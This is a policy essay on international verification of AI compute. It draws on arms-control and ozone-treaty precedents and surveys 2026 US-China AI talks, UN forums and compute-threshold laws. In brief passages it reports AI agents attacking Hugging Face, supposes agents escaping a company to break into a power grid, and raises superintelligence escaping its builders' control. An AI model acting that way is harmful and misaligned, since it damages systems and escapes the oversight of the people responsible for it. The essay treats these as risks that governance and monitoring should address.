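The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member, whether a superpower or a small state, to destroy its chemical weapons and let inspectors into its chemical plants. Diplomats negotiated the treaty by consensus at the disarmament conference in Geneva, where the United States had presented an influential draft in 1984. The American government at first wanted to keep 2% of its stockpile until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined. It dropped that demand in 1991, which removed a major obstacle. Governments signed the convention in January 1993, and it took effect in April 1997.

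Russia and the United States gave up the largest stockpiles, together more than nine-tenths of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that members declared. The United States destroyed the last of its stockpile in 2023. But both countries kept their nuclear weapons, and neither had much military use for poison gas by the 1990s.

Chemical companies helped to design the Chemical Weapons Convention's checks, partly by hosting trial inspections in the years before the treaty. The rules sort chemicals by risk, with the strictest limits on nerve agents and lighter checks on substances that factories use in bulk. Companies also had a commercial reason to want their governments to join, because the convention restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that don't belong. The American industry warned that it could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in sales a year if the United States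 stayed out. It lobbied hard for approval, and the Senate voted 74 to 26 in favor, five days before the convention took effect.

Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. The host can't refuse, but three-quarters of the executive council can stop a request they consider abusive. To protect secrets, the host may cover equipment, switch off computers or limit inspectors to a few rooms they choose at random, provided it makes every reasonable effort to answer their concerns in some other way. This arrangement, known as managed access, is probably the best existing model for inspecting a data centre. Nobody knows how well it would work after a serious accusation, because no member has demanded such an inspection.

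In 1998 the United States passed a law that allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country for analysis. The convention contains no such exceptions. Other members complained but stayed in the convention, which suggests that a powerful state can accept equal duties in a treaty and then exempt itself from some of them through domestic law.

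The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members. Israel signed but never ratified it, while Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan never signed. Egypt says it won't join while Israel remains outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so unequal nuclear rules have kept Egypt out of the chemical treaty. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, but international investigators later concluded that its air force had gone on using chemical weapons.

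### Trade bans and a fund to protect the ozone layer

In the 1980s governments negotiated limits on CFCs, ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. The United States and the European Community each wanted the world to adopt the limits they already had at home. The United States had banned most CFC sprays. The European Community had capped its capacity to make CFCs, and a worldwide cap suited its companies because they had capacity to spare. Two dozen governments settled on percentage cuts instead and signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987.

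The Montreal Protocol required the strongest countries to cut CFCs first and gave developing countries that used little of them ten extra years. It also required members to stop trading CFCs with countries outside it, so a government that stayed out would lose both suppliers and customers.

China and India, the largest developing countries, didn't sign the protocol. They argued that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay for the alternatives. In June 1990 members agreed to create a fund with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both governments had made funding a condition of joining, though it's impossible to say exactly how much the money achieved because the trade bans were starting to take effect in the same years. Developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats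 on the fund's board. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the protocol.

The leaders' restraint required less sacrifice than it appeared to. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, was working on substitutes and came out in support of international limits in 1986. Compliance was also easy to check, because anyone can measure the gases in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and the next year they traced much of the increase to eastern China without sending inspectors. Emissions fell after a Chinese crackdown. Training an AI model, by contrast, leaves no trace that another country can sample from its own territory.

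### Why states accepted or refused

| Main cause | Accepted | Refused or left anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from trade | Argentina, Brazil and South Africa joined the suppliers' club; the US chemical industry pushed for ratification | India built its own reactors and won an exemption |
| Payment | China and India joined the Montreal Protocol | North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite a promise of reactors |
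| Security gain | The superpowers and most countries without the bomb backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty | The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan; Israel and Pakistan kept their weapons |
| Perceived fairness | Euratom's members ratified after shaping the inspections; most states accepted equal duties on chemical weapons | India rejected the five exemptions; Brazil opposes making the Additional Protocol standard; Egypt rejects chemical rules while Israel stays outside the nuclear treaty |

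Most governments had several motives, so another reader might classify some of these cases differently. Argentina and Brazil, for instance, opened their nuclear plants to inspection partly because they had become democracies and stopped fearing each other. Five famous cases also can't show how often such efforts fail, since few people study proposals that never got far.

Exclusion worked best on countries that wanted trade more than a weapon. Payment worked where the technology had a substitute and money could cover the difference in cost. Neither brought in a government that thought its survival depended on the weapon. Unfair terms rarely stopped a monitoring regime from starting, but they later led to delays, demands for exemptions and resistance to stricter checks.

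### How closely does AI compute match?

Private companies own most AI chips, and the Chemical Weapons Convention shows that inspectors can work in private factories without exposing all of a company's confidential information. But inspectors at a chemical plant mostly need to know whether the plant makes or diverts certain substances, and that information reveals far less than an AI company's training records would.

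AI also changes much faster than the technologies in the five cases. Ansari reports that the training compute of frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it would have grown roughly 13,000-fold between the Non-Proliferation Treaty's opening for signature and its ratification by the Euratom countries. The chemical convention's list of substances didn't change until 2019, after attackers in England had used a nerve agent that wasn't on it. The Montreal Protocol is a more hopeful precedent. Its members can tighten limits on gases it already covers by a two-thirds vote, if that includes majorities of both the developed and the developing countries. The new limits then bind every member without further ratification. An AI agreement could let members lower a compute threshold in the same way, although a superpower would be giving up its veto.

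Dual use is a harder problem for chips than for uranium. Power stations mostly run on uranium enriched to 5% or less, while weapons usually need about 90%, so an instrument can tell one from the other. Sensors that might distinguish between an AI chip's uses are still experimental. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that if whole economies come to depend on the same chips that can train advanced AI, a treaty restricting access to them will be difficult or impossible to build. One way around this is to let countries use AI remotely without owning the chips, much as a country can buy reactor fuel without owning an enrichment plant.

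Many countries already depend on others in this way. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, and processors suitable for AI in 30 of those. The United States and China hosted 49 of the regions with such processors, and the rest of the world hosted 52. A promise of access could therefore be attractive, but the provider could withdraw access overnight, whereas a reactor keeps running for some time after its supplier leaves. Gomes also warns that if governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to smuggled chips and freely downloadable models, which nobody monitors.

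The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the suppliers' club mainly restrained countries that were behind, so they are good precedents for an agreement in which the United States and China monitor everyone else's chips. They offer little evidence of whether those two would stop training larger models themselves. The closest precedent for that is the Baruch Plan, which would also have required a leader to give up its lead and a follower to stop catching up.

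### Would great powers give up a weapon without a substitute?

Emery-Xu and colleagues make the most serious case that no precedent fits. They list arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Smaller countries have accepted such limits because a great power could protect them, but great powers have no stronger state to rely on.

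Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that several treaties are only apparent counterexamples. The 1972 ban on biological weapons covered arms that could harm the side using them and that nuclear weapons had made largely unnecessary. It had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 kept nuclear weapons out of orbit when the superpowers saw little use in putting them there. The 1972 treaty on missile defences limited systems that barely worked, and the United States withdrew once they began to look useful. The chemical weapons convention fits the same pattern because nuclear powers gave up chemical weapons but kept their nuclear missiles.

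They also argue that great powers have never accepted monitoring as invasive as the IAEA's. That is slightly overstated, because the United States and the Soviet Union stationed inspectors at each other's missile plants under their 1987 treaty. But both had other nuclear missiles to rely on, so the treaty doesn't contradict the claim about substitutes.

The claim is hard to test, because in hindsight one can find a substitute for almost any weapon, and few past technologies have been as powerful as advanced AI might be. It also concerns weapons that governments wanted and expected to control. Many supporters of AI limits think a superintelligence could escape the control of whoever built it. If the American and Chinese governments came to believe this, they would be giving up something closer to a biological weapon than a nuclear one, and the lack of a substitute would matter less. But a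 government might still cheat, as the Soviet Union did when it kept building biological weapons in secret after signing the ban.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too early to tell whether export restrictions, verified limits or a single international AI project would work best. They explain that Washington and Moscow could agree to cut their nuclear arsenals in the START treaties because, once each could survive an attack and strike back, another warhead added little. A similar agreement on AI could become possible if developers learned to build reliably safe systems and riskier ones offered only slightly more power. If each larger model still promised a decisive military or economic advantage, the two governments would have the same reason to keep training that Stalin had to keep building his bomb.

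## What have governments agreed so far, and who took part?

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, and their presidents reportedly agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. Neither country has agreed to limit the training of AI models or to let the other monitor its chips. Other governments have been working through the United Nations, a series of summits and their own laws. So far only the laws require developers to report anything about training compute.

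### From Beijing to the White House

American and Chinese officials first met formally to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts this as the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries reached before their new round of talks. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of US administration.

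When President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, he and President Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without one.

China and the United States wanted different things from the talks. China's Foreign Ministry spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. Quartz (2026) reports that he expected meetings to begin within four to eight weeks, and that China preferred technical discussions to political ones.

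Both governments seem to have reason to share Bessent's aim, since neither wants criminals to have dangerous AI. But a rule against spreading powerful models would restrict Chinese companies more, because they publish many of the strongest models that anyone can download, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs private.

The first session took four months to arrange, and relations over AI worsened in the meantime. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation. China called the accusation groundless. On 20 September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (The Straits Times, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

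Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. As he left, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) stated that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel on Saturday, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The other results included tariff cuts, a trade board and faster work on military crisis communications, but nothing on chip export controls.

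### A dispute over the name

The two governments published almost the same text about the dialogue, differing only in what they called it. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". The White House claimed that both sides had agreed to use the new term. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

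Most researchers use "superintelligence" (SI) for a future AI far more capable than people, whereas Trump means AI in general. This difference does little harm in a dialogue, where nobody has to comply with anything, but it could matter in a treaty. If a treaty required each country to report "SI incidents", one government could claim that an accident with an ordinary model didn't count.

The two sides also differ over when the dialogue began. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* cites a Chinese commerce ministry statement that He and Bessent held the first session in September. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports a US administration plan for inaugural talks in November.

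### What would count as an incident?

Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the fact sheet doesn't define an incident. It is also unclear what each government would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that officials would need named contacts, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures. He sees it as an advantage that the two countries can use the channel without trusting each other first.

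Previous direct lines between the United States and China have not always worked. After American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. An AI alert could also fail before it is sent, because the government might not know that anything had happened. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A company would have had to tell US officials about something like this before they could warn Beijing. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, criticises the proposal for leaving out the private sector.

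A working channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If AI agents escaped from an American company and broke into a Chinese power network, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick call could correct that. But Beijing would learn through the channel only what Washington chose to report. Inspectors or chip records could expose a training run that a government wanted to hide, but the channel would not, because a government would have no reason to report its own cheating.

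### November in New York and Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he hoped the next talks would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging methods could help with later verification, because two governments can't easily compare test results if their tests measure different things, though it wouldn't give either government access to the other's models.

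Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American rule on renting chips abroad took effect. China had threatened countermeasures two days earlier, but CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese account of the meeting mentioned chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account included promises of an action plan for stable relations and more cooperation on AI and drug control.

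The most specific result came from Bessent, who said in a television interview the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. In Xinhua's much less specific version, quoted by Rediff (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control".

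In the interview, quoted by Reuters, Bessent first described the understanding as covering "any military decisions" and then as covering "major military actions". The second version would let an AI system choose targets in a small operation without human approval. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring from outside would be very hard, since an observer who sees a drone strike can't tell whether a person approved it. The understanding covers far more than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer.

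Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the AI dialogue, but accounts of the meeting don't describe a separate session on AI. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the chances of AI safety talks had probably shrunk since the scandal over Nvidia chips that allegedly reached China. She said Chinese officials could see a fight within the US government and didn't know whom to talk to.

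### Before the Miami summit

As of early December 2026, Trump and Xi are about to meet for the fourth time this year, at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Representatives of 18 countries besides the United States are expected to attend, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). The G20 could bring in many of the states that the bilateral talks leave out. But the US government has asked the group not to govern AI, according to Stan, and as host it has much influence over the agenda.

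Military contacts have advanced further than AI talks. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and that a working group on encounters at sea met in Shanghai later that month. The US, Chinese and Russian leaders also issued a joint statement on nuclear risks, energy and United Nations reform. The newspaper doesn't list AI among the topics.

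The two governments may have little time for anything more ambitious. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and a new Congress with Democratic majorities meets the same month. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects more retaliation on both sides after that.

### Two governments, two preferred forums

None of the 2026 meetings produced a limit on training compute, a shared chip registry or a right to inspect a data centre. The governments' stated aims help explain why. The United States wants to reduce shared dangers without giving up its lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China also wants to reduce these dangers but objects to measures that would stop it from catching up. Its Foreign Ministry calls for the United Nations to have a central role.

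Governments disagree over the forum partly because they disagree over the terms, and, as Krasner argued, who takes part affects who wins. In bilateral talks, the United States can use its control of chips. At the United Nations, where each member has one vote in the General Assembly, China can seek support from developing countries. Asia Times (2026) reports that in July China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly developing ones. But China also benefits from the bilateral talks, because they give it equal standing with the United States, which has about seven times as much computing power.

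### The United Nations, Shanghai and the summits

In September 2024 United Nations members agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments. The General Assembly settled the details in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts, who serve as individuals for three years and publish a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. It can't tell governments what to do, and its mandate excludes military AI. In February 2026 the assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

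The UN General Assembly scheduled the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Any UN member can take part, but the dialogue can't bind anyone.

China's Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, probably with headquarters there. He presented it as a way to coordinate national rules and technical standards and to help developing countries use AI. That could attract countries that want access to frontier models and see little danger in them. The proposal didn't include inspectors for data centres, but an organisation that coordinates technical standards could later influence what chips record, even if it started with development aid.

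The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, where the United States and China both signed the declaration. Seoul followed in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, and the emphasis moved from catastrophic risks towards investment and access. In Paris, China signed the main statement, but the United States and Britain refused to. All the declarations are voluntary. In November 2026, Canada, France and others endorsed a non-binding declaration on AI safety, but neither the American nor the Chinese government did.

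| Forum | Who takes part | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Exchange views and send alerts |
| UN scientific panel | 40 independent experts | Assess evidence on non-military AI |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Debate and exchange experience |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation | Countries that join China's initiative | Coordinate standards and share technology, as first proposed |
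| AI summits | Invited governments, companies and researchers | Issue voluntary declarations |

The forums with the most members have the least access to computing power, so none of them could start monitoring now. The scientific panel might still help negotiators if it produced a neutral estimate of how quickly China's chip industry will grow, but it would need data that companies and governments are not required to provide.

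### Thresholds that already have legal force

Several laws already use training compute to decide which developers have special duties. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who offers a model in the European Union, including companies based elsewhere. A developer must notify the AI Office of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. The two weeks can begin before training ends, since companies plan large runs in advance.

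The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Its records must include the amount of compute it used, and the AI Office can ask for them. Since August 2026 the office has been able to enforce these duties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California, New York and South Korea set a higher threshold, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. California's law has been in force since January 2026, but most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. South Korea sets its threshold in the rules that implement its AI Basic Act.

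| Law | Threshold | Whom it reaches | What the government learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers offering models in the EU | Which models pass the threshold, training compute and serious incidents |
| California | 10²⁶ FLOP, plus $500 million in revenue for most duties | Frontier developers, many of them based in the state | Safety plans and critical incidents |
| New York, from 2027 | 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Large developers with models operating in the state | Safety plans and incidents, within 72 hours |
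| South Korea | 10²⁶ FLOP | Developers serving the Korean market | Risk assessments and safety measures |

President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to report large training runs made the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP prominent. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the threshold later that year, and New York and South Korea also use it. This fits Mattli and Büthe's view that early specifications can last. Legislators can avoid a long technical argument by copying an existing threshold, and companies already know how to do the calculation.

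Negotiators of an international agreement could start the same way, by asking other governments to adopt the European definition of training compute and the European duty to notify. Companies that already comply in Europe would have little extra work. Chinese rules mostly depend on whether a company offers a service to the public, so China would have to add a compute threshold or persuade the others to do without one.

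Starting negotiations from these laws would suit the leading developers, because no existing law stops a company from training a larger model and each relies largely on the company's own count of the compute it uses. GPT-4, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, exceeds the European threshold but not the Californian one. The draft treaty to prevent superintelligence would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute. If 10²⁶ FLOP became the accepted figure, the treaty's supporters would begin negotiations with a threshold 100 times higher than the limit they want.

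The laws also leave gaps that matter more between rivals than inside one market. The EU's rules exclude AI that governments use only for military or national security purposes. A company that trains a model for its own use and never offers it in Europe may not have to notify anyone there. Nobody counts chips under these laws, so inspectors couldn't detect a hidden training run by finding a discrepancy in the count. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so the California and New York rules may not last.

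The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law unless the European Parliament or member governments object. Countries that had copied the European rules would then have to adopt a change they had no vote on or keep an outdated threshold.

### What can other states bargain with?

States outside the leading two can pool their markets or their supplies. The EU hosts little AI compute, but American developers comply with its rules because its companies and 450 million people are valuable customers. Smaller countries could get similar attention if they adopted common rules.

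In a hypothetical example, three countries have data centres that could host a banned training run. The two superpowers lose 1 point if one of the three stays outside their agreement, 3 points if two do and 6 if all three do. The loss grows because a secret project could be run in more places. A country that bargains alone, while the other two join, can ask for at most 1 point. If the three bargain together, they can ask for up to 6 points, or 2 each.

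The coalition would be hard to hold together. The superpowers could cut their loss from 6 points to 3 by persuading one country to leave, so they could offer that country up to 3 points, which is more than its equal share of 2. The coalition would need to ensure that members lost something by leaving, such as access to a shared stock of chips.

Because ASML has no competitors, the Netherlands could hold up the production of advanced chips by itself. It would gain less power from a coalition than the three countries in the example would. But joining with Japan and South Korea might make that power safer to use, because the United States would find it harder to punish several allies at once. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could ask for seats on the body that runs a compute regime in return for enforcing its export rules.

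Hosting talks takes less power. A host can invite countries that the superpowers would leave out and put their concerns on the agenda, but it can't make its guests agree, as France found at the Paris summit. Switzerland or Singapore might have more influence by hosting something the superpowers need, such as a jointly guarded cluster for rerunning training. A host that both sides trusted would be hard to replace once the equipment was in place.

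Weaker states can also withhold legitimacy by refusing to endorse rules they didn't write. The 117 votes for the UN panel show how isolated the United States can be on a question of principle, but they didn't change its policy. Refusal would hurt the superpowers more if they needed cooperation, such as local inspections or honest customs records. Keohane expected this problem when the strong have control without authority.

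A developing country might also refuse to join until members offer it chips, training or remote access to models, much as China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol until its members created a fund. This works only if the members need the country to join. China and India could have produced enough CFCs to undo other countries' cuts, but a country with a few hundred AI chips poses little threat to a limit on frontier training. Countries that might later host large data centres have a stronger bargaining position, and they would probably do best to ask for these benefits before accepting the supplier's licence conditions.

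### Relying on someone else's monitors

A state that can't monitor the superpowers may still benefit if they monitor each other. France or Brazil would be safer if inspectors stopped a dangerous American or Chinese project, no matter who employed the inspectors. Many weaker states may therefore end up using a monitoring system they don't govern, which would save them the cost of satellites, sensors and expert staff. Some would prefer this to having no monitoring system.

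The difficulty is that the two governments might keep a violation quiet while they settled it between themselves. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that one of them breaks the agreement, and inspectors discover 80% of violations. If they publish everything they find, a year without an announcement leaves about a 2% chance of an undiscovered violation:

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.02

If the superpowers announce only half of what inspectors find, a year with no announced violations still leaves about a 6% chance of a violation that other countries don't know about. The lack of announcements is less reassuring to those countries, even though the inspectors are just as good as before.

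France tried to avoid this kind of dependence in 1978, when it proposed an international satellite agency to check compliance with arms control agreements. A 1981 UN study found the idea technically feasible. The United States and the Soviet Union, which already had their own satellites, opposed it, and governments never created the agency.

Smaller states had more success with nuclear test monitoring. In 1976 Sweden proposed an international group of scientists to work out how to share seismic data, which can reveal underground explosions. The group worked for about two decades, and its results became a basis for the monitoring system of the 1996 test ban. The treaty still hasn't taken effect, but its stations operate and every country that has signed it can get the data. Middle powers could do the same for compute by designing the sensors and record formats before the superpowers reach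 an agreement. Having helped build the system, they would find it easier to gain a right to its results.

The comparison is only partly encouraging, because a seismic station in one country can detect an explosion in another, but a sensor on a data centre's power supply needs the owner's permission. If the superpowers shared the raw readings with 190 governments, they might also reveal secrets about how they train models. Smaller states might therefore have to settle for a verdict and a way to check that nobody had altered the evidence behind it.

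### Would two states be enough?

There is a strong case for starting with only the United States and China. About 82% of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in those two countries, and their companies train nearly all the largest models, so a monitoring agreement between them would cover most of what worries people. Two governments would also have fewer objections to settle. If each government independently had a 95% chance of accepting a given text, two would both accept it about 90% of the time, while twenty would all accept it only 36% of the time.

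Events in 2026 partly support this argument. Bessent proposed the incident channel on 20 September, and the White House announced it five days later. The UN took 17 months to go from promising a scientific panel to appointing its first members. But the channel was easy to agree on because it required little, and the same two governments had taken four months to arrange their first session.

The 18% of computing power outside the two countries is also substantial. If that share applies to the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counts worldwide, it comes to about 3.1 million. A tenth of those, used together at 40% utilisation, could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about three months. American companies own much of the computing power outside the two countries, so the United States could monitor some of it without asking the host country. Soon after signing their own deal, the two governments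 would need other countries' cooperation to monitor the rest.

The 1963 nuclear test ban shows how a small group can write an agreement that others then join. After years of failed talks, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on the text in ten days, then opened the treaty to everyone. More than 100 countries signed within a few months. France and China, which were still developing their weapons, refused and tested in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Most signatories had no plans to test a bomb, so they gave up almost nothing by signing. A compute agreement on the same pattern would probably also attract many members quickly, but the most important members would be the countries planning frontier models of their own.
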